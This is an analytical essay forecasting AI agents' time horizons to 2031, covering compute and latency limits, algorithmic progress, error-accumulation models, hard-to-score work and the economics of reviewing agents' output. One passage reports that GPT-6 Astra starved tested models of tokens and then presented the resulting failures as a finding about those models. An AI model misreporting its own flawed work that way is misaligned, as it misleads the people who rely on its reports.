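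Latency sets a firmer limit near 2e31 FLOP. A run of that size trains a model with about 400 trillion parameters on 8,000 trillion tokens. With four million tokens in a batch, that takes two billion updates. Three months contain about eight million seconds, which leaves 4 milliseconds for each update. If the model has 120 layers, the chips have to exchange results about 480 times per update: twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back. At 9 microseconds per exchange, this takes 4.3 milliseconds even if the arithmetic takes no time at all. In general:

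*N* ≤ (*t* × *B*) / (80 × *L* × *s*)

where *t* is the length of the run, *B* the number of tokens in a batch, *L* the number of layers and *s* the delay per exchange. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, the paper behind these estimates, give rounder figures of about 1e28 for the loss of efficiency and 1e31 for the wall.

The formula also gives three ways to raise the limit. Doubling the batch size halves the number of updates, which allows twice as many parameters and four times as much compute. Doubling the length of the run allows the same increase, though few developers want to spend more than six months on a model that may be out of date when it is finished. Reducing latency would also help, but latency has improved more slowly than any other important property of AI chips since 2017.

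Each batch provides an estimate of the best adjustment, and beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, more text barely improves that estimate. The critical batch size seems to rise as training runs get larger. Epoch AI's main calculation allows for some growth and finds that chips would work efficiently up to about 2e28 FLOP. With the steeper growth that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2024, a good batch for 820 trillion tokens would contain about 180 million tokens, and the limit would be about 3e30 FLOP. The 2e29 run falls between these limits, so whether it would be efficient in three months depends on how fast the critical batch size grows, which researchers had measured only on much smaller models.

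### The physical floor

Every chip turns electricity into heat, and physics sets a minimum for the heat released when a chip erases information. In 1961, Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature *T* must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 uses about 700 watts to do 1e15 operations a second, or 7e-13 joules per operation. That is enough energy to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. One operation on 16-bit numbers has to erase far fewer, so the H100 is far from this limit. In theory, a computer that never erased anything could avoid the limit.

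Present chip technology will reach its efficiency limit earlier, because its transistors and wires need much more energy than Landauer's minimum to work reliably. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that chips of the current type could become about 200 times as efficient as they were then. If efficiency keeps improving at the recent rate of about 40% a year, chips would reach that limit in nearly 16 years, around 2039. Progress could slow before then as further gains get harder, but this limit does not explain why agents would stop improving by 2031.

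### Better models from the same compute

The main reply to all these limits is that a model's ability depends on more than its training compute. Developers also find better algorithms (designs, training methods and ways of choosing data) that let them reach a given ability with less computation.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 1e26 FLOP, including some that were the most capable available. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute involved and that much of the recent progress came from algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that compute remains an important basis for AI research.

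Training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP in early 2023. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since then, leading models would have reached about 7e27 FLOP by November 2026. A model trained with 1e26 FLOP used only five times as much compute as GPT-4, yet the best models' 50% time horizon rose from minutes to about a work week over the same period.

Anthropic's statement does not cover every model. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forum user Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, may have used more than 1e26. The company's figure does include reinforcement learning. A smaller model can also benefit from training data that a larger one helped produce, and the larger model's compute would not appear in the smaller one's total.

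Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated the general rate of algorithmic progress. It put many models on one scale of ability, then used families of models that Meta had trained in the same way but with different amounts of compute to measure how much ability rises with compute. It attributed the remaining improvement among leading models to algorithms, and found that the compute needed for a given ability fell about sixfold a year.

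The sixfold figure is very uncertain, because only three families had enough data. One implied a fourfold gain and another a twentyfold gain, and the whole range ran from no gain to fiftyfold. If the central estimate is right, five years of algorithmic progress would be equivalent to multiplying compute by almost 8,000, more than the 2,000-fold gap between 1e26 and 2e29.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

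Epoch AI's scale makes it possible to estimate what happens if training compute grows more slowly. The best models had gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, of which algorithms accounted for about 0.3. *My picture of the present in AI* gives algorithms a somewhat larger share, perhaps 60–80% of progress. Epoch AI also found that a model's time horizon was roughly:

*h* = e^(3.69*A* − 4.58)

where *A* is its ability on this scale. An extra 0.55 units therefore multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, and an extra 0.3 units multiplies it by 3. The table applies these rates to the 40-hour horizon of November 2026.

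| Growth in training compute | Ability gained per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Horizon in December 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year, as in the past | 0.55 | 4.1 months | 1.2 million hours (600 work years) |
| 2.5-fold a year | 0.45 | 5.0 months | 190,000 hours (94 work years) |
| None | 0.3 | 7.5 months | 11,000 hours (5.6 work years) |
| None, lowest estimate for algorithms | 0.1 | 23 months | 260 hours (6.5 work weeks) |

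The long extrapolations in this table are no more reliable than those above, and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is already shorter than the table's fastest. Comparing the rows is more useful. If training compute stopped growing, agents would still improve at roughly the average pace since 2019. In the worst case, the horizon would grow more than sixfold by the end of 2031. A plateau would require algorithmic progress to almost stop as well.

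Progress might at least slow down. Tadepalli points out that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and the sixfold gains came while companies were rapidly adding chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, progress depends on compute to the power of 0.45. If a company's experiment compute stayed flat for a year instead of quadrupling, it would therefore progress at only about 54% of the pace it would otherwise have reached. After two such years, it would progress at about 29% of that pace. More labour from AI could make up for some of the loss.

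Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a method might save 10% at 1e20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 1e25. If runs stopped growing, developers would get no further such gains. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, as he guesses they do, because compute changes little in that time.

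A constraint that affected only the largest training runs would therefore do much less harm than one that also left fewer chips for experiments. Limits on data movement and latency affect only the largest runs, since companies can run thousands of small experiments side by side. A shortage of power or chips would affect the experiments too.

### Enough compute to run the agents

Running a trained model (inference) doesn't require all of a company's chips to work on the same calculation, so the company can spread its agents over many sites. The data-movement limits on training therefore hardly matter for inference, but total power and chips still limit how many agents the company can run.

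Longer tasks use more compute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the number of tokens needed rises in proportion to the length of the task, a 40-hour task needs 60 million and a 400-hour task 600 million. If the longest tasks AI can complete became ten times longer in a year while the computing power of the world's chips tripled, the chips could run only 30% as many of the longest tasks as before, unless developers found ways to use less compute per token or fewer tokens per task.

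Signs of such a squeeze appeared in 2026. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to its *AI scaling*. The price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year. Higher prices reduce the number of jobs worth giving to agents, without making the agents less capable. A company with an agent that could finish a month-long project might use it only for a few valuable projects. Agents would then keep becoming capable of more autonomy, but the amount of work they did alone would grow only as fast as the supply of chips and the efficiency of the models allowed.

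## Testing whether agents fail on long or hard-to-score work

More chips and better algorithms matter only if they let agents do longer and more useful work. Some critics think agents will reach a limit however much companies spend. They argue that small errors accumulate over a long task, that some tasks are mathematically impossible for language models, or that training can't teach good judgement where nobody can score the results quickly.

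### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is:

*P* = *p*ⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, made this argument about tokens in talks in 2023. He said each new token has some chance of leading the answer away from anything correct, so a long enough answer almost certainly goes wrong. He concluded that developers could not fix this without redesigning the models.

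However, the formula is very sensitive to *p*. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% per step gives the agent the same 37% chance of completing a task ten times as long, with 1,000 steps instead of 100. The formula therefore implies a ceiling only if errors stop becoming rarer and agents can't repair the ones they make.

### A half-life for agents

Real work doesn't come in equal steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced the steps with minutes of human working time. In his model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

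*P* = 2^(−*t* / *h*)

As in METR's formula, *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, which here acts as its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving for *t* gives the longest task the agent can do with any required chance of success:

*t* = *h* × ln(*P*) / ln(0.5)

For an 80% chance of success, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.322, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 13 hours. For a 99% chance, the ratio is 0.0145, and the horizon is 35 minutes.

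METR's data suggest that the 80% figure is too high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the 0.322 his model predicts, given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues generally found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon. At that ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of only 7 to 10 hours.

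Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that agents probably don't fail at a constant rate, and that their failure rate falls as a task progresses. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added one parameter, *k*, to the curve:

*P* = 2^(−(*t* / *h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so the agent does worse on short tasks than the half-life model predicts and better on long ones. Hamilton found values of *k* between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

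| Required chance of success | Half-life model (*k* = 1) | Hamilton's curve (*k* = 0.6 to 0.9) | METR's curve, as steep as for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 to 11 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 to 4.9 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 to 22 minutes | 8 minutes |

The bottom row is an extrapolation, because Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure horizons confidently even at 95%. But on every curve, an agent that can often do a week's work is reliable only on much shorter jobs.

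In the half-life model, the 99% horizon has to double about six times to reach 40 hours, or one work week. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would happen around September 2028. With *k* at 0.6, it would take ten doublings, until about December 2029. At seven months per doubling, the average pace since 2019, the dates move to mid-2030 and late 2032. Even at that pace, agents could therefore take until after 2031 to do week-long work with high reliability.

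### Whether failure becomes more or less likely along the way

A failure rate that falls during a task could be an encouraging sign that agents settle in and recover from early mistakes, or it could come from averaging over easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent fails at 1% per hour on one kind of task and 50% per hour on another, and faces both equally often. It completes about 75% of one-hour tasks and 45% of ten-hour tasks. If its failure rate stayed at the one-hour average, it would complete only about 5% of the ten-hour tasks. The agent therefore appears to become more reliable the longer it works, even though its failure rate on each kind of task is constant.

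Ord recognised this problem in his original essay. It also complicates the comparison with people. They succeeded on about half of METR's 1.5-hour tasks and over a fifth of its 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict 6%. People may be better at repairing mistakes, or the data may mix stronger and weaker workers.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, by Ruiqi Zhao, proves that the usual time-horizon curves cannot show how an agent's failure rate changes during a task. Any curve with *k* below 1 is compatible with a rate that falls, stays constant or rises. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao discusses two analyses of METR's repeated runs that point to a *k* above 1, and therefore to a rising failure rate. But both assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task.

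Zhao tested a version of that assumption. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of either 24 or 48 sums, each using the previous result. The first 24 sums were the same in both chains. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, extending the chain from 48 steps to 96 cut the success rate on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points. Both models also failed more often in the second half of the longer chain than a constant failure rate would predict.

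In these experiments, the models did worse than LeCun's formula predicted because the same steps were harder in a longer task. For Qwen3-8B, the main cause appeared to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. However, both models are small and did the sums without tools. An agent that can run code could write a short loop to do them.

### How agents get past their mistakes

Most mistakes in real projects don't ruin the result at once. When a test reveals a bug, an agent can fix it and carry on, as a programmer would. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it can complete tasks ten times as long as an agent that makes mistakes at the same rate and repairs none.

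Kwa and colleagues saw such an improvement when they read failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and by a newer model. The newer model adapted to its mistakes much more often instead of repeating an action that had not worked. It still struggled when it lacked clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had pointed it to.

The length of today's runs also shows that the simple form of LeCun's argument cannot apply to tokens. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated 20-hour cyberattack took models at least 30 million tokens. Even if a model wrote only a tenth of these and read the rest, it would have to make fewer than one fatal error per 4 million tokens written to have a 50% chance of success without repairs. Models must make extremely few fatal errors, repair many of their errors, or both.

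*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) examines how small gains in accuracy per step affect the length of task a model can complete. If *p* is the accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(*p*) steps without error, which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Models at 99.9% and 99.99% would look almost identical on a test of single steps. To isolate this effect, the researchers gave models the full plan and all the facts they needed, and asked them only to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models completed many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step.

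They also found that models were more likely to make new mistakes when the earlier text contained mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering did. However, Zhao's models were also reasoning models and still did worse on longer chains, so reasoning does not remove every harmful effect of length.

Software can also split a long job into parts and check each one. If a job has 40 parts and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each, it finishes the whole job only 1.5% of the time. If a test catches every failure and the agent gets three tries at each part, the figure rises to 96%. The real gain is smaller, because an agent that has failed a task once tends to fail it again. The method also requires a test that catches the failures.

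In Ord's original model, if the failure rate halves every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months at every level of reliability. This matches the nearly equal growth that METR found at 50% and 80%. The horizon would reach a ceiling if some part of the failure rate stopped falling. Suppose an agent misunderstood what its client wanted once per 100 hours of work on average, and no test could reveal it. Even if the agent made no other kind of mistake, its 50% horizon could not exceed 69 hours. Nobody has yet shown that the failure rate has such a floor, but one seems most likely where agents get little feedback.

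### What mathematics rules out

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) bases a different argument on how much computation a language model does. Nearly all such models are transformers, which perform a fixed sequence of operations for each token. Processing an input of *N* tokens takes on the order of *N*² × *d* operations, where *d* is the length of the lists of numbers the model uses internally. Processing a hard question therefore takes no more operations than processing an easy one of the same length.

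Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965 that, for any computation budget of this kind, some problems need more. A transformer that answers immediately therefore cannot solve every instance of such a problem correctly. The Sikkas extend this argument to checking another agent's answer. If confirming that a delivery route is the shortest takes more computation than a model performs, the model cannot reliably confirm it.

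This mathematical limit is real, but it applies to a model that answers without working anything out. A model that first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning does at least 100,000 times as much computation as it does for one token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that such reasoning lets idealised transformers solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the number of reasoning steps can grow as a polynomial of the input length. The Sikkas correctly reply that real reasoning budgets are far too small for the hardest problems.

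An agent can, however, write a program to do the computation. A delivery van with 25 stops, including the depot, has about 3 × 10²³ possible round trips, and no language model could compare them all in its reasoning. But a well-known method from the 1960s finds the shortest one in roughly 20 billion operations, which a laptop can do in about a minute or less. The agent needs only a few dozen lines of code to run it. For much larger problems, it can use a method that finds a nearly optimal route, as delivery companies do.

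Some problems are too large for any computer to solve exactly. Human experts can't solve them exactly either, so such problems don't explain why an agent would fail at work that people can do.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns the checking of software. It states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. A short example shows why:

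- Imagine a checker that always determines correctly whether a program will ever delete a file.
- Take any program X, run it in an enclosure where it cannot delete anything, and add an instruction to delete a file once X has finished.
- The combined program deletes a file exactly when X finishes, so the checker would also reveal whether X ever finishes.
- Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every X, so the checker cannot exist.

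The theorem means that no agent, and no software that people use to check agents, can check every possible program perfectly. But it doesn't limit how long a project an agent can complete, and many practical checks are still possible. For example, engineers can require programs to use only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, or to come with a proof that a simple program can verify. A checker can also reject any program it can't verify. This excludes some harmless code, but that is often acceptable.

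Both results rule out a guarantee that covers every case. To establish a ceiling on agents, someone would have to show that ordinary long projects contain the impossible cases and that agents cannot avoid them. This is unlikely for software, because the time horizon grew from two seconds to a work week while models remained transformers. The limits in these theorems therefore did not hold earlier agents back.

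### Work that no program can score

The argument about judgement has much better evidence. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. If a program can test a piece of code in a minute, one computer can score 1,440 attempts in a day. Finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing might take six months, and the result may be due to luck. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have deliberately targeted.

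An automatic score can also miss much of what makes work useful. In August 2025, METR published a study of 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them. But when METR's staff reviewed 15 of its solutions, none was ready to add to the project. The four that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original tasks took. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

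The model is now old and the sample was tiny, but the study is still useful because it separates two explanations for the gap between benchmarks and real work. When a program did the scoring, the tasks were no harder for the agent than benchmark tasks of similar length. The gap appeared when people judged the work by all the standards of a working project.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend more on judgement. Models had to design AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and score philosophical arguments, which Newsroom America reported they did less well than people. It also reported that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These findings are hard to reconcile unless a design can pass METR's bar without being worth using. If it can, models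 have improved at this kind of judgement but have not yet produced a design that METR's staff would want.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against the standards for human staff. The best two models in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch could hand over a task only to a model that met all of them.

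In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still put so much into one chart that readers would have struggled to understand it. Even the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the employee standard in the November round, according to Hong.

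These failures roughly follow LeCun's formula, with requirements in place of steps. Suppose a report has to meet 20 criteria and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 90% per criterion, it meets all of them 12% of the time. At 95%, it does so 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82%. An employer who counts only finished work would see little progress for a long time and then a rapid rise. Real criteria are neither independent nor equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models may be meeting the easier ones first, so the remaining 35% could take much longer than the first 65%.

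One of Epoch's tasks has already gone through this change. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the trial and partly automated it in its daily work. Because of the removal, the average score understates progress. For example, if five remaining tasks averaged 65%, keeping a sixth with a score of 100% would raise the average to 71%.

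A large gap between AI's abilities at different kinds of work becomes a lasting limit only if the weaker ability stops improving. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. A 100-fold gap is 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, screen work would be about two years behind.

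### Better judgement than the experts

The best evidence against a ceiling on judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which studies how to choose experiments, something researchers often consider a matter of taste. *TasteVal* gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone, to separate the quality of the decisions from coding skill.

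Opus 5.5 needed about 43% as much experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task to make the same progress, which made it 2.3 times as efficient. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5's result.

TasteVal is hard to reconcile with the view that models only imitate judgement. But its tasks differ from Epoch's because researchers can measure how much progress each experiment brings, and participants see the results before choosing the next one. The study did not ask models to decide which question was worth studying, or to notice that nobody would understand the final chart. A model could therefore score well on TasteVal and still do poor work at Epoch.

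The disagreement is about how well judgement transfers from work that can be scored to work that can't. If practice on thousands of scored experiments also teaches a model to recognise a promising question, open-ended work will follow programming after a delay. The gap between them will widen if the model learns only how to raise a particular score. The improvement in evaluation design supports the first possibility. In support of the second, Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest, although OpenAI's staff may also have been giving agents harder work.

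Besides relying on transfer, developers can ask another model to score essays, designs or research plans, and use those scores for training. METR identified this as an important open question in its 2025 study. If the scores are good enough, the lack of automatic tests is no longer a fundamental obstacle. But a judge with the same blind spots as the agent would reward the wrong things. A model that read only GPT-6 Astra's write-up might have accepted its faulty finding about the pilot experiment.

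### What would show the gap closing

The most convincing sign would be a model that meets Epoch's employee standard on the same open-ended tasks that today's models fail, as judged by reviewers who do not know whether a person or a model did the work. Epoch would need to fix the task list in advance and keep solved tasks in the average. Better results on TasteVal or on automatically marked tests such as FrontierMath would not be enough.

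METR could run a similar test by mixing AI-designed evaluations with ones that people designed. The human designs would give a baseline for how hard the task is, since researchers may reject many of their colleagues' ideas too. METR also has other tests for tracking such skills across model releases. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used a benchmark of conceptual arguments and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

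The ratio of METR-style horizons to those inside companies is also a rough measure to follow. Naam put it at 33 for OpenAI at 80% success. If it stays there while the METR-style horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work is growing just as fast but is about 18 months behind. On tasks of comparable difficulty, a falling ratio would show that real work is catching up, while a rising one would show that the delay is getting longer, even if agents are still improving at both.

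A wide gap alone would not be enough evidence of a ceiling. Several generations of models would have to score about the same on open-ended tasks while continuing to improve on programming and mathematics. The tests of open-ended work are too new to show this pattern, and Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. If the pattern did appear, agents could still take on increasingly long projects that software can test, but people would have to keep judging the rest.

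## Working out when unsupervised agents pay

If agents can finish long projects but people still have to judge the results, a company can accept an agent's mistakes, pay someone to check the agent's work, or pay someone to do the whole job instead. Cost would limit autonomy if the agent's mistakes cost more than it saves, or if running it costs more than hiring someone.

### The comparison a company faces

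For a single job, the expected cost of using an agent with human review is:

*A* + *R* + *q*(1 − *c*)*D*

Here *A* is the price of the agent's run, *R* is the price of the review, *q* is the chance the agent fails, *c* is the share of failures the reviewer catches, and *D* is the damage from an uncaught failure. Without review, the cost is *A* + *qD*. The company then compares the lower of the two totals with the cost of a person, who also makes mistakes. The formula omits the cost of repairing the failures the reviewer catches.

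Suppose a review costs $100 and catches 80% of failures. It prevents damage worth 0.8 × *q* × *D* on average, so it pays for itself only if:

*D* > 100 / (0.8 × *q*)

Review pays only when a failure costs more than $1,250 if the agent fails 10% of the time, or more than $6,250 if it fails 2% of the time. These thresholds are the average cost of catching one failure. With a 10% failure rate, ten reviews cost $1,000 and include one failure on average, which the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching. With a 2% failure rate, the company has to pay for fifty reviews to include one failure on average.

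The table also assumes that the agent's run costs $20 and that a person would charge $600 for the job and make the same mistake 1% of the time.

| Damage from an uncaught failure | Agent alone, fails 10% | Agent with review, fails 10% | Agent alone, fails 2% | Agent with review, fails 2% | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $140 | $40 | $124 | $610 |
| $5,000 | $520 | $220 | $120 | $140 | $650 |
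| $100,000 | $10,020 | $2,120 | $2,020 | $520 | $1,600 |

When the failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, the cheapest choice for the job with $5,000 at stake changes from an agent with a reviewer to an agent alone. For the job with $100,000 at stake, it changes from a person to an agent with a reviewer. Better agents remove supervision from ordinary work but create new demand for it on riskier work. A company could end up paying for more review in total while checking a smaller share of what its agents do.

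### Why supervision disappears without a decision

This company's managers can exempt more jobs from review each time the agents improve without changing their rule, which is to review a job whenever that saves more than it costs. If the failure rate on a fixed set of jobs halves every seven months, as in Ord's original half-life model, the threshold rises from $1,250 to $6,250 in about 16 months.

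Cheap automated checks have the same effect even if the agent doesn't improve. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of jobs, and a second AI model that costs $1 per job catches 60% of those failures. Only 4% of jobs then contain a failure for a human reviewer to find. If the reviewer still catches 80% of those, human review pays only when a failure costs more than $3,125.

But as agents improve, companies also give them harder work. On a new kind of job where the agent fails half the time, the threshold is only $250, so a careful company would review nearly everything. Long jobs also tend to have more at stake, although they cost more to review. The amount of supervision that remains therefore depends on how quickly companies move agents on to work they can't yet do reliably.

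Irreversible damage is the best economic reason to keep a reviewer. If an agent deletes a folder that has a backup, *D* is the few minutes it takes to restore the folder. Without a backup, *D* could be months of work. Only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so this reason applies to a small part of what agents do. A company can shrink it further with backups, spending caps and test environments, which may be cheaper than paying reviewers indefinitely.

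Companies can also get the calculation wrong, because they have to estimate *q* from experience. Suppose an agent makes a million-dollar mistake once in 1,000 jobs. Review then prevents $800 of damage per job on average, so it is easily worth $100. But the company has a 61% chance of seeing no such mistake in its first 500 jobs. If it relies on its own record, it will probably stop reviewing too early. It may also ignore damage to other people unless the law or an insurer makes it pay.

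### Whether agents become too expensive to run

A $20 run is cheap compared with what the heaviest users spend. *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $162 worth of tokens a day in July 2026 and over $600 by mid-August. The Rundown AI reported that the median was $2,400 a day by October, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the top researchers' use at up to $23,000.

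Emberson describes the recent pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Another year of monthly doubling would bring median use to almost $10 million per researcher per day, so this growth has to slow soon.

These figures use the prices OpenAI charges customers, which differ from its own costs. At those prices, $2,400 a day for 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays comes to about $53 per agent hour. If the agents work three times as fast as people and 46% of their work succeeds, successful work that would take a person an hour costs nearly $40. This is a rough estimate, because it divides the median researcher's bill by the average agent running time per researcher. Heavy users raise that average, so the typical cost per hour is probably higher.

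OpenAI's staff seem to value the agents highly. The Rundown AI reported that the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team of ten would lose four people. If the other six each used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, the trade would save money only if each lost colleague cost more than $3,600 a day. But the choice was hypothetical, and the respondents were not spending their own money.

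Elsewhere, cost has begun to restrict how much work some companies give to agents. Early in 2026, some companies encouraged staff to use AI as much as possible and even ranked them by usage. By the summer, IT之家 reported, more companies were finding that the productivity gains might not justify the bills.

### Ord's case that longer horizons cost more per hour

Agents can cost more to run without becoming worse value. If an agent can do a task ten times as long for ten times the money, each hour of work costs the same. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord therefore proposed tracking an "hourly" cost, defined as the cost of an agent's attempt at a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the hours a person would need for the task.

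Ord estimated agents' hourly costs from a METR chart showing how each agent's horizon grows with its budget. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The cost per task rose from about $10 to $240, about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours and still failed half the time, while a human software engineer cost $120 an hour.

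Agents with longer horizons generally had higher hourly costs. Ord concluded that part of METR's trend comes from spending more on each task, and that practical use will increasingly lag behind it. He called his evidence moderate. The chart covered only a few models, and he had not plotted their costs against release dates. METR had also estimated the prices of some OpenAI models from those of an older one, so those estimates may have been several times too high.

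More fundamentally, the method can overstate an agent's hourly cost, because the budget on METR's chart is the most that an agent may spend on any task, including tasks much longer than its 50% horizon. Suppose an agent needs a $40 budget to reach a two-hour horizon because a few eight-hour tasks use all of it, while a typical two-hour task costs $5. Dividing the budget by the horizon gives $20 an hour, but the agent does two-hour tasks for $2.50 an hour.

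Based on token counts in METR's data and public prices, successful runs near an agent's 50% horizon seem to typically cost about 3% of what a person would, and this share does not seem to have risen as horizons have grown. This may be an underestimate, since agents probably succeed more often on the cheaper tasks of any given length. Agent use by OpenAI's researchers costs far more, roughly a third of Ord's $120 human rate, perhaps because they give agents messier work. Neither figure supports the view that agents already cost more than people, but the gap between them suggests that the relative cost depends heavily on the type of work.

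### How falling prices change the answer

Once an agent can do something, the price of doing it falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cost of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill over about three years. The price of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

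*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other, earlier estimates that put the annual decline in cost anywhere from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance. Better hardware is one reason runs are getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord compared the costs of ever longer tasks, while Roodman and Bye followed the price of a fixed level of performance. Suppose METR's horizon keeps doubling every *d* months, each year's new horizons cost *g* times as much per hour as the last year's, and the price of any given ability falls *f*-fold a year. Once the newest abilities cost more than people, the longest task worth giving to an agent doubles every:

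*d* × (1 + ln *g* / ln *f*) months

For example, if each year the hourly cost of new horizons triples and prices fall 13-fold, each year's progress takes an extra ln 3 / ln 13 = 0.43 years to become affordable. The table uses METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Annual growth in the hourly cost of new horizons | Prices fall 13-fold a year | Prices fall 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
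| Threefold | 5.1 months | 6.2 months |
| Tenfold | 6.8 months | 9.0 months |

Rising costs would delay the use of agents on longer tasks but not stop it. Even in the worst case here, the affordable horizon would more than double every year. The main uncertainty is that nobody has measured whether prices fall as fast for week-long jobs as for the short questions and puzzles that make up most benchmarks.

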